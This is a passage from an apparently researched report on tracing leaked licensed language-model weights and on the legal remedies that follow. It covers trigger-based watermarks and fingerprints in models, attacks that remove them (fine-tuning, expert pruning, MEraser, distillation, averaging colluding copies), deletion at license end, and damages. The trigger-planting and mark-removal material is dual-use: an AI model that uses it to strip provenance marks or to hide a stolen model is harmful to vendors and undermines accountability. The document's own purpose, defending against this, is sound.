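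A vendor can also look for signs that one model descends from another, even if it planted no identifying marks in the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the leaked miqu weights with Llama 2. The probability of such a close resemblance between independently trained models was about 2 in 10³⁰⁸. For two other models with the same design, it was 54 and 57 percent.

That is overwhelming evidence that miqu descends from Llama 2, which Mensch had already said. But Meta made Llama 2, so the test doesn't even show that miqu was Mistral's, and every early customer's copy would presumably have given the same result.

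### Identifying the customer

Liu and colleagues designed their method for vendors with many licensees. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Each customer gets a secret 16-digit code. Each digit is from 0 to 3, so there are about 4.3 billion possible codes.

The vendor first trains 64 small sets of adjustments, one for each possible digit in each position of a customer's code. To make a customer's copy, it merges the 16 sets that match that customer's code into the weights. Each position has a secret trigger, which could be an invented word such as "zephyrquartz". When the vendor enters the trigger, the adjustments push the router toward a particular expert, and the choice of expert reveals the digit. Without a trigger, the model should behave almost normally.

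Training the adjustments took one to two hours on a single graphics chip for the two models that Liu and colleagues timed. Making each customer's copy then took at most a few seconds. They tested five models with about 7 to 31 billion weights and pools of 100 to 10,000 licensees, and identified every unaltered copy when they could read its weights. They recovered the full code in 234 of 240 tests when they could only send questions and read the answers, using 128 questions per copy.

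The marked models kept about 97 percent of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent. A bank that pays for a leading model might object to a loss like that.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to mark each customer's copy without changing the model's behavior. The vendor reorders and rescales the weights differently for each customer. It needs the leaked file to read the mark, because every copy gives the same answers. A thief who understands the method could presumably remove the mark by reordering the weights again.

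Tracing has also been studied in federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. A coordinator sends each organization a copy, which creates much the same problem as licensing. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks each participant's copy of a language model and reports nearly 100 percent verification using only queries to the model. But participants receive new versions repeatedly during training, while a licensee may keep one finished model for years.

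### Which changes a mark can survive

People compressed, decompressed, fine-tuned and merged miqu, so a useful mark has to survive all of these changes. Liu and colleagues tested their own marks against several kinds of change.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Compression of the marked weights | Reading the weights recovered every code, even at two bits per weight with two of the three compression methods |
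| Light fine-tuning | At least 98 percent of digits remained readable from the router's choices |
| Removal of the least-used quarter of experts in the marked layers | Only 69 to 77 percent of digits remained readable from the router's choices, but reading the weights still recovered every code |

The fine-tuning test used only about 600 texts (300 steps of two texts each), and a hospital adapting a model to its medical records could easily use far more. Removing experts barely affected the model's quality, so a thief could do it and still have a model nearly as good. A vendor should therefore try to get the leaked file itself rather than rely on querying a website that runs the model.

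Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 8 billion weights to give particular answers to secret questions. Each question and its answer form a fingerprint. The answers are unusual but sensible, so neither the questions nor the answers stand out. The researchers could add 24,576 fingerprints without much loss of quality. When they added 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on other data, more than 60 percent survived. A vendor could put a different set in each customer's copy and still have thousands left after a thief altered it.

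Merging is harder to test for because models can be merged in so many ways. *modelDNA* (2026) reads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from a model with 7 billion weights and can work out the proportions in which several models were merged. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares patterns that training leaves in the weights, and its method could still recognize descendants after fine-tuning, merging of adjustments, pruning and compression. The method doesn't show which of two related models came first or who owns either one. Both methods can help a vendor find descendants of a leaked model, but the vendor still needs a per-customer mark to identify which customer's copy leaked.

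*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool thieves can use, called MEraser, which trains a model to forget its secret answers and then trains it again to restore its general ability.

A more thorough thief can use distillation, training a new model to imitate the original. Karim and colleagues found that imitating only the original's outputs erased every mark they tried. However, they tested small classifiers in federated learning, and distilling a large language model well takes a lot of computing power. An employee who posts a file on a message board is unlikely to go to that effort, but a rival company or a government might.

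### Customers who combine their copies

Two customers can also average their copies, an attack called collusion. The copies differ only in their marks, so the average works about as well as either copy, but its marks are harder to read. In tests on image classifiers in federated learning, *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging two copies kept accuracy high but made most of the ordinary marks unreadable.

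Vendors can respond with Tardos codes, which make some values of each digit common among customers and others rare. The vendor keeps the probability of each value secret and scores every customer's code against the leaked copy, digit by digit. If the leaked digit has a value that customers receive with probability *p*, a customer with the same value gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and any other customer loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.

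For a value that one customer in ten receives, a match therefore adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent customer matches a tenth of the time, so the gains and losses cancel on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0). The colluders match more often because the leaked digits come from their codes, so their scores keep rising as the vendor reads more digits. The vendor accuses only customers whose scores pass a threshold.

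This works only if each digit in the combined copy matches one of the colluders' digits. But a combined neural network can give an answer that none of the original copies would have given. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues address this by simulating collusion while embedding the marks.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of these codes against groups of up to 100 colluders. The table shows the largest groups in which they identified every member in every trial.

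| Length of code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 5 colluders | 2 | 0 |
| 16 digits | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 digits | 64 | 16 | 8 |

These results are for simple averaging, when the vendor has access to the combined weights. If the evidence is ambiguous, the method identifies no one. Karim and colleagues traced 712 of 720 two-member mixtures in their federated system, also without identifying an innocent participant as a source.

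Colluders who offer the model as an online service can run their copies side by side instead of averaging them, and refuse any question on which the answers differ. This defeats fingerprints that are unique to each customer. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random selection of about a quarter of the customers, so that colluders share some fingerprints without knowing which. With more than 2,048 fingerprints spread across 2,048 copies, they nearly always caught at least one member of a group of three.

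*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to prevent collusion by marking image generators so that a copy made by combining several marked copies no longer works.

Most leakers probably have only one customer's copy. But a company could license the model twice through two subsidiaries, and a vendor that marks each site's copy separately to narrow down the source also gives a single customer differently marked copies. An administrator with access to two sites could then average their copies.

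### The risk of accusing an innocent customer

The more customers' marks a vendor compares with a leaked model, the more likely it is to get a false match. Suppose it checks the marks of 200 innocent customers, and each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of a false match. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent.

| Error rate per comparison | Chance of a false match among 200 innocent customers |
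|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.005% | 1% |

At the 1 percent rate, the vendor should expect two false matches. Even if the real leaker is on the list and always matches, only about one in three matches will be correct. False matches are much less of a problem if other evidence already points to one customer and the vendor tests only that one.

Ordinary tests of whether one model descends from another aren't accurate enough to trace a leaked copy to a customer. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports 90 to 95 percent precision for a method that only asks a model questions, so 5 to 10 of every 100 models it identifies as descendants are not. The paper also notes that a company may take legal action based on such a result.

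Planted marks can be far more reliable because the vendor can check many of them. Suppose a customer's copy has 1,024 of Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints, which no other customer shares. If the vendor accuses the customer only when more than half match, their formula gives a probability of at most about 2 in 10²⁵ that an unrelated model would meet that threshold. In their tests, 77 percent of 1,024 fingerprints survived fine-tuning, so a leaked copy would still be well above the threshold.

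Such tiny numbers depend on the errors being independent, and changes to a model can make them correlated. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set a false-accusation limit of one in a million, but with one setting of their code they got a noticeable number of false accusations against particular participants after combining, pruning and retraining some models. A careful vendor would run its test on altered copies of its own model, including copies made for other customers, before accusing anyone.

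### What a court would need beyond a match

No court appears to have ruled on a watermark in leaked model weights, so this part is inferred from how the methods work and from ordinary contract law. In a US or English civil case, the vendor normally has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. A match with a very low error rate would be strong evidence of whose copy leaked, but the customer would still have several possible defenses.

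The customer could argue that the vendor itself leaked the copy. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a leak by the recipient from a leak by the server that issued the same copy. With Liu and colleagues' method, anyone who has the vendor's original model and its adjustments could take seconds to make a copy with any customer's mark. A reseller or cloud company may also have handled the file.

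To prepare for this argument, a vendor could give an outside party a hash of the customer's code and of the marked file before delivery, which would later prove that nobody had changed the records. The vendor could also delete its own marked copy after delivery and log everyone who can make a new one.

The customer will want its own expert to repeat the test, so the vendor will have to reveal at least some of the secret triggers. Nasery and colleagues assume that a fingerprint may become useless once the vendor has used it, because thieves can block a trigger they know about. A vendor with thousands of fingerprints can reveal a few hundred and still have enough left, but one with 16 triggers would need a court order to keep them confidential.

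Proof that a leaked copy came from a particular customer doesn't identify the person who took it, because administrators, contractors and intruders may all have had access to the same marked copy. Access logs can narrow the list of suspects. If a contractor's account read the whole file on March 9 and the model appeared online on March 11, the vendor has a much better case than with the mark alone. The form of the leaked file can also help. If it is identical to the customer's own compressed version, it probably came from somebody with access to that version.

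The vendor must then show that the customer broke a promise, and whether it did depends on the license's standard of care. A bank that met Mistral's standard may not have breached its duty even if it lost the weights to a foreign intelligence service. Under a bare promise of confidentiality like Cohere's, the leak itself may be enough to prove a breach.

A customer may not be liable if an employee leaks the weights on purpose, because an employer isn't always responsible for what its staff do for their own reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. A license can avoid much of this argument by treating the acts of the customer's staff and contractors as the customer's own, as NVIDIA's does.

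A license could also presume that a leak came from the customer if an independent expert confirms a match, unless the customer proves otherwise. Mistral's watermark clause doesn't go that far. A customer would have good reason to resist such a term, since it may not have the logs to prove its innocence. In return for accepting it, the customer could reasonably ask for a maximum error rate and access to the vendor's own records.

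## What happens to the weights when the license ends?

When a license ends, the customer normally has to stop using the model and delete it, often within a week. The customer may then give the vendor a certificate of destruction, a signed statement that it has deleted every copy. The vendor can rarely check this statement, and even an honest customer can get it wrong, because finding every copy is much harder than deleting a known one.

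### The published exit terms

The table compares the terms that Mistral AI and Cohere publish for customers who buy through another company. A cure period is the time a customer has to fix a breach before the vendor can end the contract.

| | Mistral AI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Cure period | 30 days after written notice | 14 days after notice |
| Grounds for suspension | A breach, unpaid fees, legal reasons or a risk of harm | A breach of the use restrictions, unauthorized or illegal use, or a possible export violation |
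| Time to delete | 7 days | 5 days |
| Copies covered | Those in the customer's possession on its own infrastructure | Those in an environment that the customer owns or controls |
| Customized versions | Included | Not mentioned |
| Certificate | Always | If Cohere asks |

A customer can lose its license without doing anything wrong. Mistral's terms end automatically when Mistral's agreement with the reseller or cloud company ends, so a hospital could have seven days to delete its model because of a change in a contract it wasn't party to. If Mistral discontinues a product, however, it promises at least six months' notice. Cohere can make a client stop using any part of a product that a third party claims infringes its rights.

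Mistral's rule on customized versions has a gap for fine-tuning stored separately from the weights. The customer owns the "developments" it makes to customize a model, and a customized product is the model combined with those developments. A bank that has merged its fine-tuning into the weights must therefore destroy the result. If it kept its adjustments in a separate small file, it could argue that it owns the file. The file would be of little use without the original weights, but the bank could apply it to any copy it licensed later or had failed to delete.

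Cohere bars these clients from modifying its products, which may be why its deletion clause doesn't mention fine-tuned versions. The clause requires the client to "remove from or delete" the products from its environment. Read literally, it would let a client comply by moving a drive that holds the products to someone else's premises. Cohere's confidentiality clause closes most of this gap, because it also covers reproductions and extracts, and requires the client to destroy, return or delete all the covered material it possesses.

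Mistral AI's additional terms for direct customers contain no deletion clause for the end of the license, so the main agreement presumably has one. The company's research license, which isn't an on-premises deal, has the shortest and strictest clause. Mistral AI can terminate that license for any breach without a cure period, and the user must then permanently delete "any copy" of the models and their derivatives, wherever it is.

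### Why suspension and cure periods do little after a leak

Suspension works well for a hosted model because the vendor can disable the account. On an air-gapped network, a suspension notice is only an instruction to stop. The servers will keep running the model until an administrator shuts them down, unless the vendor has built in an authorization that expires.

Suspension doesn't require a Mistral customer to delete anything either, because that duty begins only when the terms end. A suspended customer could keep, throughout the dispute, all nine copies stored in the small installation described earlier.

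Cure periods make sense for breaches that a customer can fix, such as an unpaid bill or a shared login. A customer that ignores a breach notice has 37 days to delete the model under Mistral's terms and 19 days under Cohere's. But a connection of one gigabit per second can transmit a 200-gigabyte file in about 27 minutes, and once a stranger has the file, the customer cannot cure the breach.

If the weights leak, the vendor probably doesn't have to wait to end the license. Mistral can suspend access at once, and French law, which governs its terms outside the US, lets a party end a contract for a serious breach without a warning period if the matter is urgent. But ending the license removes only the copies the customer still has, not the leaked file, and those copies may be the ones the vendor has least reason to worry about.

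Fast deletion can even hurt the vendor, because the disk a customer wipes on day seven may hold evidence of who copied the weights. Defense contractors have a legal duty to preserve images of affected systems, and courts can penalize anyone who destroys evidence they should have kept. A better clause, which neither published license has, would pause deletion after a suspected leak and have an outside investigator hold the logs and disk images under seal.

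### What deletion has to reach

The weights are easiest to remove from the running servers. When an administrator removes the software package, the weights disappear from the list of files. Their contents usually stay on the disk until other data overwrites them, so recovery software may be able to restore them.

Backups are harder to erase. Tapes store data in sequence, so an operator normally can't erase one file without rewriting or destroying the whole tape, which may also hold payroll or patient records. Many companies also lock their backups for a fixed period so that ransomware attackers can't delete them. If a bank locks each backup for 90 days, its staff can't meet a deletion deadline of five or seven days. Contracts that cover business data often let the customer keep backups until the normal schedule overwrites them, as long as the customer still protects them. Neither Mistral's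 nor Cohere's deletion clause has that exception, so a customer with locked backups would have to break its promise to delete the weights or sign a false statement.

A disaster-recovery site, a second set of machines that takes over when the first fails, can hold a second copy of everything. If it copies the main site continuously, it will probably copy the deletion, but it may also keep snapshots from before it. A site that the customer switches on only for a yearly test is worse, because switching it on could bring back last year's model months after somebody signed the deletion certificate.

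To find the fine-tuned and compressed versions, the customer needs to search by file structure, as a good auditor would. Drives that no longer respond are another problem, because they can't carry out a command to wipe themselves but a laboratory may still be able to read them. Technicians often send broken drives back to the manufacturer for a warranty replacement. Some hardware makers let the customer keep them for an extra fee, which is worth paying for a server that holds weights.

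The published wording is weakest in covering contractors' machines. A consultant's laptop isn't the customer's infrastructure, and a copy on it may not be in the customer's possession. The customer would still have a duty of confidentiality, but a vendor that wants these copies deleted should also require each contractor who could download the weights to sign a certificate of deletion.

### How to erase a drive

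NIST's guidelines on erasing storage media, revised in September 2025, keep three levels from the previous version. Clearing a drive means overwriting it or resetting it with ordinary commands, which prevents data recovery with simple tools. Purging it means using a method that prevents recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory, such as a special erase command built into the drive. Destroying it means shredding, melting or otherwise ruining it so that it can't store data again. NIST now mostly refers readers to other standards for the details of each method, including one from the engineering body IEEE.

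The difference between clearing and purging matters for the solid-state drives that model servers use. These drives contain spare storage that the operating system can't address, and move data around to spread wear. Overwriting the whole visible drive can therefore leave pieces of the weights in the spare area.

NIST also accepts cryptographic erase, in which the user destroys the encryption key instead of the data. It takes seconds and works on every copy encrypted with that key, including those on locked backups and failed drives. But the customer must have encrypted the weights before storing them and must know where every copy of the key is. If the vendor holds the key, as in the hardware-protected designs described earlier, it can do much of the deletion itself. This is a strong argument for encrypting the weights at delivery, because the customer can't later encrypt a backup tape it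 has forgotten.

Neither Mistral nor Cohere specifies how the customer must erase the weights. Mistral requires the customer to "destroy" all copies, which a lawyer could read as NIST's strictest level of data sanitization or as ordinary file deletion. For a valuable model, a vendor should ask for at least NIST's "purge" level.

### What a certificate is worth

NIST's sample certificate covers a single piece of media and records details such as the serial number, the erasure method and tool, how the result was checked, and who did the work. The claim in a license certificate, that no copies remain, is much broader. Even perfect NIST certificates for every drive on the customer's list would show only that the customer erased those drives, not whether the list was complete.

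Even a large, well-funded company can fail to dispose of data securely. Morgan Stanley closed two data centers in 2016. According to a September 2022 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its wealth-management brokerage hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of hard drives and servers. The mover sold many of the devices to a third party, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them.

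Morgan Stanley learned of the problem in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he could read the firm's data on drives he had bought. The firm recovered some devices but not the vast majority. During a separate program to replace branch equipment, it couldn't find 42 servers. The branch devices could encrypt their contents, but the firm had left the encryption software switched off for years.

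The OCC had already fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million in October 2020. It found that they had failed to vet and monitor the companies doing the work and had kept no adequate inventory of the customer data on the devices. The SEC fined Morgan Stanley $35 million for failures that affected about 15 million customers over five years. Morgan Stanley settled both cases without admitting or denying the findings.

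If a software vendor had asked Morgan Stanley in early 2017 to certify that it had destroyed everything in those data centers, somebody would probably have signed in good faith, and the statement would have been false. The fines wouldn't have helped the vendor, because both regulators acted to protect the firm's customers. A bank that lost only a vendor's weights in the same way might not be fined by a regulator.

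A deletion certificate still has some use, because a named manager has to ask whether the work is finished before signing it, and a knowingly false certificate could support a fraud claim. It is more useful if the customer attaches the drives' serial numbers and the vendor compares them with its download records and earlier lists of copies. The vendor can also use any audit right that survives the license, which under the published terms lasts for a year after the license ends.

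### When the customer disputes the duty to destroy

*Arm v. Qualcomm* shows that a customer may have a serious argument for keeping what it built. Arm designs processor technology and licenses it to chip companies. The startup Nuvia developed processor cores under such a license, and Qualcomm bought Nuvia in 2021. Arm said the license couldn't pass to Qualcomm without Arm's consent, ended it in early 2022, and demanded the destruction of designs made under it. Qualcomm replied that its own license from Arm covered the work, and continued to develop the chips.

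Arm sued in August 2022. In December 2024 a federal jury in Delaware found that Qualcomm hadn't breached Nuvia's license and that Qualcomm's own license covered the chips, but the jurors couldn't agree whether Nuvia had breached. In September 2025 the judge ruled for Nuvia on that claim too and denied Arm a new trial. Arm said it would appeal. By then, more than three years after the lawsuit began, Qualcomm was selling computer processors based on Nuvia's work.

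The outcome depended on the wording of two chip licenses, so it's a loose guide to model weights. But a similar dispute could easily arise if a bank with its own Mistral license buys a competitor that also has one, and thinks its own license covers the competitor's fine-tuned model. A vendor can avoid much of the argument by stating that each license covers only listed copies and that no other agreement excuses the licensee from destroying them.

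### Customers that can't stop at once

A bank that screens payments for fraud with a licensed model needs a replacement in place before it deletes the model. The EU's DORA requires contracts for services that support critical or important functions to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves to an alternative. If DORA applies to the license, Mistral's seven-day deadline is very hard to reconcile with that rule, and the bank would need different terms.

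Cohere has a right to terminate when a client becomes insolvent, but it may be unable to use that right against a failed US bank. Federal law generally lets the FDIC, acting as receiver, keep the bank's contracts in force despite such a clause.

HIPAA requires hospitals to plan for emergencies, including how to keep critical processes running, but it doesn't entitle them to keep a vendor's model after the license ends. A hospital that uses such a model to sort urgent scans should negotiate a transition period before it signs the license, and keep a way of working without the model.

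A transition period doesn't have to cover every copy. If a hospital with the modest installation runs the original model, it could delete six of the nine stored copies in the first week: those on the download machine and the portable drive, both backups, and the fine-tuned and compressed versions. It would keep the two server copies to run the model and the registry copy as a spare. While the hospital tested a replacement, the vendor could charge for the extra months and forbid new copies.

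A regulated customer may also want an archive copy. For example, a bank may need to show how the model behaved if a borrower challenges a loan decision two years later. Mistral's terms make no exception for archive copies. The vendor could instead agree to keep the exact version and run it if a dispute requires it.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best-documented case of a large customer trying to stop using a closed model. The Pentagon ended the relationship after the dispute described earlier over limits on military use, and Anthropic didn't press for a quick exit. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed a "smooth transition" and wanted to avoid depriving forces of tools during major combat operations.

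President Trump gave the military six months to remove Anthropic's AI technology. A March 6 memo set the limit at 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Officials were to prioritize systems supporting the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

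Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline moved back twice. It was originally August 27, six months after the public announcement. The March memo moved it to September 2, and a nearly identical memo dated April 2 moved it to September 29. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until May 21.

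A source close to Palantir, whose software gave military staff access to Claude, told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The slow part was undoing each connection to other software and getting security approval for the replacement. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

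On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said the Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports these figures but mentions no outside check of them. No public statement appears to confirm that the department met the deadline.

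The 90 percent figure also measures how much work has moved to other models, not how many files have been deleted. An office can switch all its users to ChatGPT in an afternoon and leave Claude's weights on the old servers and their backups for years. The department has a reason to keep them because, as Breaking Defense points out, a judge could order agencies to undo the removal.

Contractors had to certify they had complied, and they reported their use of Anthropic's products through an online form. These certificates and reports are probably weak evidence about the weights, because most contractors presumably used Claude as a hosted service or inside another company's software and never held the weights. Some may not have known they used Claude, since suppliers build on one another's products. The certificates also go to the government, not to Anthropic.

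Anthropic told the appeals court that it can't log in to Claude on classified systems, so it can't confirm the deletion. Amazon reportedly ran the machines, so it could perhaps confirm that the files were gone from its own storage, if secrecy rules allowed it. The department's inspector general or a congressional committee could also investigate, but neither is known to have looked for leftover weights.

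Agencies generally destroy classified drives at the end of their working lives instead of selling them, so any weights left on them are less likely to turn up at an auction than Morgan Stanley's customer records were. But the drives could be destroyed years after the last user has switched to another model.

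## How much money could a vendor recover after a leak?

A vendor could win a large judgment against a company that deliberately used its stolen weights, but it would probably recover only a small part of its loss from a careless customer whose contract caps liability. Cohere's published license and one of Mistral's do not cap the customer's liability, while Mistral's current direct terms appear to cap it at a year's fees. No court appears to have valued leaked model weights, so the best guides are ordinary contract law and cases about other software.

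### The claims and what the vendor must prove

The vendor's main claim against the customer is breach of contract. The vendor must prove that the customer broke a promise about the weights, that the breach caused the loss, and, with reasonable certainty, how much was lost. The customer normally owes only for losses that both sides could have foreseen when they signed.

The vendor can sue for trade secret misappropriation even if it has no contract with the defendant. *Computer Sciences Corporation versus Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (Higginson, 2025), a US appeals court opinion, sets out the federal tests. The information must be valuable because it's secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The defendant must have acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, and must have known or had reason to know that this was improper.

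An employee who posts the weights online would meet these tests, and a company that downloads them after the press has reported the leak might too. A hospital that lost its copy to a hacker probably would not, because it didn't knowingly disclose anything. If the vendor's own license ends the customer's duty of confidentiality after five years, as NVIDIA's does, a defendant could also argue that the vendor stopped taking reasonable measures.

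Mistral's and Cohere's published terms require the customer to cover the vendor's losses only when a third party makes a claim against the vendor. This indemnity doesn't cover the vendor's lost sales.

| Defendant | Likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Breach of contract | A liability cap, and proof of carelessness under some licenses |
| Employee who leaked the weights | Trade secret misappropriation | The employee can't pay |
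| Customer's contractor | Trade secret misappropriation, and breach of contract if it signed an agreement with the vendor | Proof that it knew the limits on its access |
| Company that uses the leaked model | Trade secret misappropriation | Proof that it used the model and had reason to know it was stolen |

All of these claims also depend on evidence of where the leak came from.

### How courts measure the loss

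Lost profit is the usual measure of damages in a contract case. Suppose a vendor earns $200 million a year in profit from a model, expected to sell it for another 18 months, and loses a third of those sales because of the leak. The lost profit is $100 million.

The customer's expert would dispute each of those numbers. Most banks wouldn't run a stolen model, so the vendor might lose only a tenth of its sales, which would reduce the loss to $30 million. Eighteen months may also be too long, since a better model could replace this one within a year. Mistral isn't known to have published an estimate of its loss from the miqu leak, so that case doesn't help settle these arguments.

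In a trade secret case, a court can instead base damages on what the defendant gained. A rival that uses the leaked weights to avoid spending $60 million on training its own model might have to pay that $60 million, even if the vendor can't identify any lost sales. But someone who posts the weights on a message board for free gains nothing, so the vendor would recover nothing from them under this measure, even though they may have done the most harm.

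A court can also award a reasonable royalty, the price a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on for a license. The customer's own fee is an obvious starting point, but it covers only the right to run the model in one organization, and no vendor would sell the right to publish its weights for the same price. The two sides could therefore propose very different royalties.

US federal law lets the court add punitive damages of up to twice the compensation if the misappropriation was willful and malicious. Courts don't normally add them for an ordinary breach of contract, and French courts generally don't award them at all.

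Juries have awarded hundreds of millions of dollars in trade secret cases, though judges often reduce the awards. IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025) lists several awards from that year. One jury awarded a medical device company $452 million, which later fell to $59.4 million in exchange for a permanent injunction. A California court added $195 million in punitive damages to a jury's $605 million award against the oil company Phillips 66.

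### What the published terms say about liability

| Terms | Limit on what the vendor owes | Limit on what the customer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, through a reseller | 12 months' fees | None |
| Mistral AI, through a partner | 12 months' fees, with exceptions that include confidentiality | None |
| Mistral AI, direct | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

Cohere limits its own liability to what the client paid in the 12 months before the problem arose, and excludes liability for lost profits. Both limits protect only Cohere, so it could claim its full loss from a client that leaked the weights.

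Mistral AI's published terms for customers who buy through a partner also limit only Mistral's liability. Under Section 6.2, nothing limits either side's liability for breaching the license, the use restrictions or the duty of confidentiality. That list omits Section 2.5, the clause that specifically protects weights. This matters little under the current terms, because the customer's liability is uncapped and the weights are also confidential information. But a customer that negotiated a cap without changing the list could argue that the cap covers a failure to report a leak under Section 2.5.

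Mistral's direct terms are better for a customer that loses the weights. ConductAtlas quotes the version dated September 25, 2026, which limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid Mistral in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* quotes another clause that bars both sides from claiming indirect and punitive damages, "including loss of profits". The customer could argue that this clause completely rules out the vendor's largest loss. Mistral would answer that it excludes only indirect lost profits and that a leak causes direct ones.

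ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that on August 5 Mistral removed the cap's exception for breaches of confidentiality. That report is weaker evidence than the quoted clauses, because a model generated it and no person had read it. It also doesn't quote the cap's remaining exceptions, one of which could still cover some leaks.

If the report is right, Mistral may have made the change to limit what it owes if it leaks a customer's data. But the cap applies to both parties, so the change also limits what a customer owes for leaking Mistral's weights. An on-premises customer may send Mistral hardly any data, so for these deals Mistral probably gave up more than it gained. Mistral could restore the exception in the order form, and may well do so for customers who receive weights.

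After a leak, Mistral AI can request steps to limit the damage at a direct customer's expense. The cap may not cover these costs, because Mistral could argue that the customer is carrying out a duty rather than paying damages.

A liability cap doesn't protect every customer. In France, a company can't rely on one after a deliberate or grossly negligent breach. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach. A customer that sold the weights to a competitor would therefore probably owe the full loss. A hospital that forgot to close a contractor's account would probably keep its cap, unless a French judge found the mistake grossly negligent.

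### Why large customers negotiate caps

Suppose a bank pays $2 million a year for a model, its liability is capped at one year's fees, and a leak costs the vendor $100 million. The vendor can recover $2 million, or 2 percent of its loss. The table shows what the vendor could recover under other terms, assuming that $99 million of the loss is lost profit and $1 million is the cost of investigating and responding to the leak.

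| What the contract allows | Vendor recovers | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees, with lost profits excluded | $1 million | 99% |
| One year's fees | $2 million | 98% |
| Five years' fees | $10 million | 90% |
| A separate $25 million cap for leaks | $25 million | 75% |
| No cap, if the bank can pay | $100 million | 0% |

Long (2026) explains in *The Liability Cap* that a cap and an exclusion of consequential damages can together reduce recovery almost to nothing. Long discusses customers' claims against vendors, but the arithmetic is the same for a vendor's claim.

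The bank has good reasons to insist on a cap on its liability. If it estimates a 1 percent chance each year of a leak that costs $100 million, unlimited liability adds $1 million a year to the expected cost of a $2 million license. Its risk managers also have to plan for the worst case, which they can't do without knowing how much the vendor might claim.

A vendor also can't recover more than the customer is able to pay, even if the customer's liability is unlimited. A clinic with $5 million in assets may sign Cohere's license, but it couldn't pay a $100 million judgment. The vendor could recover much more from a bank that has a $25 million liability cap and can pay that amount.

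A separate, higher cap for leaks is therefore a likely compromise, although outsiders can't tell how common it is. The bank will often ask for the same cap to apply when the vendor loses the bank's data. A vendor that never receives the bank's data can easily accept that.

### Agreed damages and the rule against penalties

A contract can set the amount the customer will pay for a leak, so the vendor doesn't have to prove its lost sales. Weights seem well suited to such a clause because the loss is hard to estimate. The published terms of Mistral and Cohere don't contain one.

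A court may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that it considers a penalty. In the US, the sum generally has to be a reasonable estimate of the likely loss. California courts presume that a sum agreed between businesses is valid unless it was unreasonable when they signed. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. French judges can reduce a sum that is manifestly excessive, or raise one that is absurdly low.

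If the license requires the bank to pay $50 million for "any unauthorized disclosure", the bank would owe the same sum whether the weights appeared on a public website or an engineer left an encrypted laptop in a taxi and got it back an hour later. A court could easily call that a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The vendor could still sue for its actual loss, but it would have to prove the amount.

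A scale of agreed sums would be safer. The bank might owe $100,000 for reporting late, $2 million if a readable copy left its control and came back, and $50 million if strangers published the weights. The vendor should keep a record of how it chose the numbers, including what it spent on training and how much it expected to sell. The contract must also say whether the cap applies to the agreed sums, because a $2 million cap may reduce a $50 million payment to $2 million.

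### Epic Systems v. Tata

Epic Systems, a Wisconsin health-records software company, had a protected website for its customer Kaiser Permanente. A consultant from Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, posed as an employee to get wider access to the site. According to AIPLA's *Tata Wins Trim of $420 Million Judgment in Trade Secrets Case* (2020), he downloaded thousands of documents over two years.

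Tata sold a product called Med Mantra that competed with Epic's software. Justia's *Epic Systems Corp. v. Tata Consultancy Services Ltd* (2020) describes how Tata compared the two products in a spreadsheet and used it to try to enter the US market and take Epic's customer.

Epic sued Tata rather than Kaiser Permanente and won a $940 million verdict, which the courts later cut to $280 million (Easterbrook, 2025, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited*). The trial judge reduced the compensation and applied a Wisconsin law that limits punitive damages to twice the compensation. The appeals court then held that the US Constitution allowed no more than $140 million in punitive damages, the same amount as the compensation.

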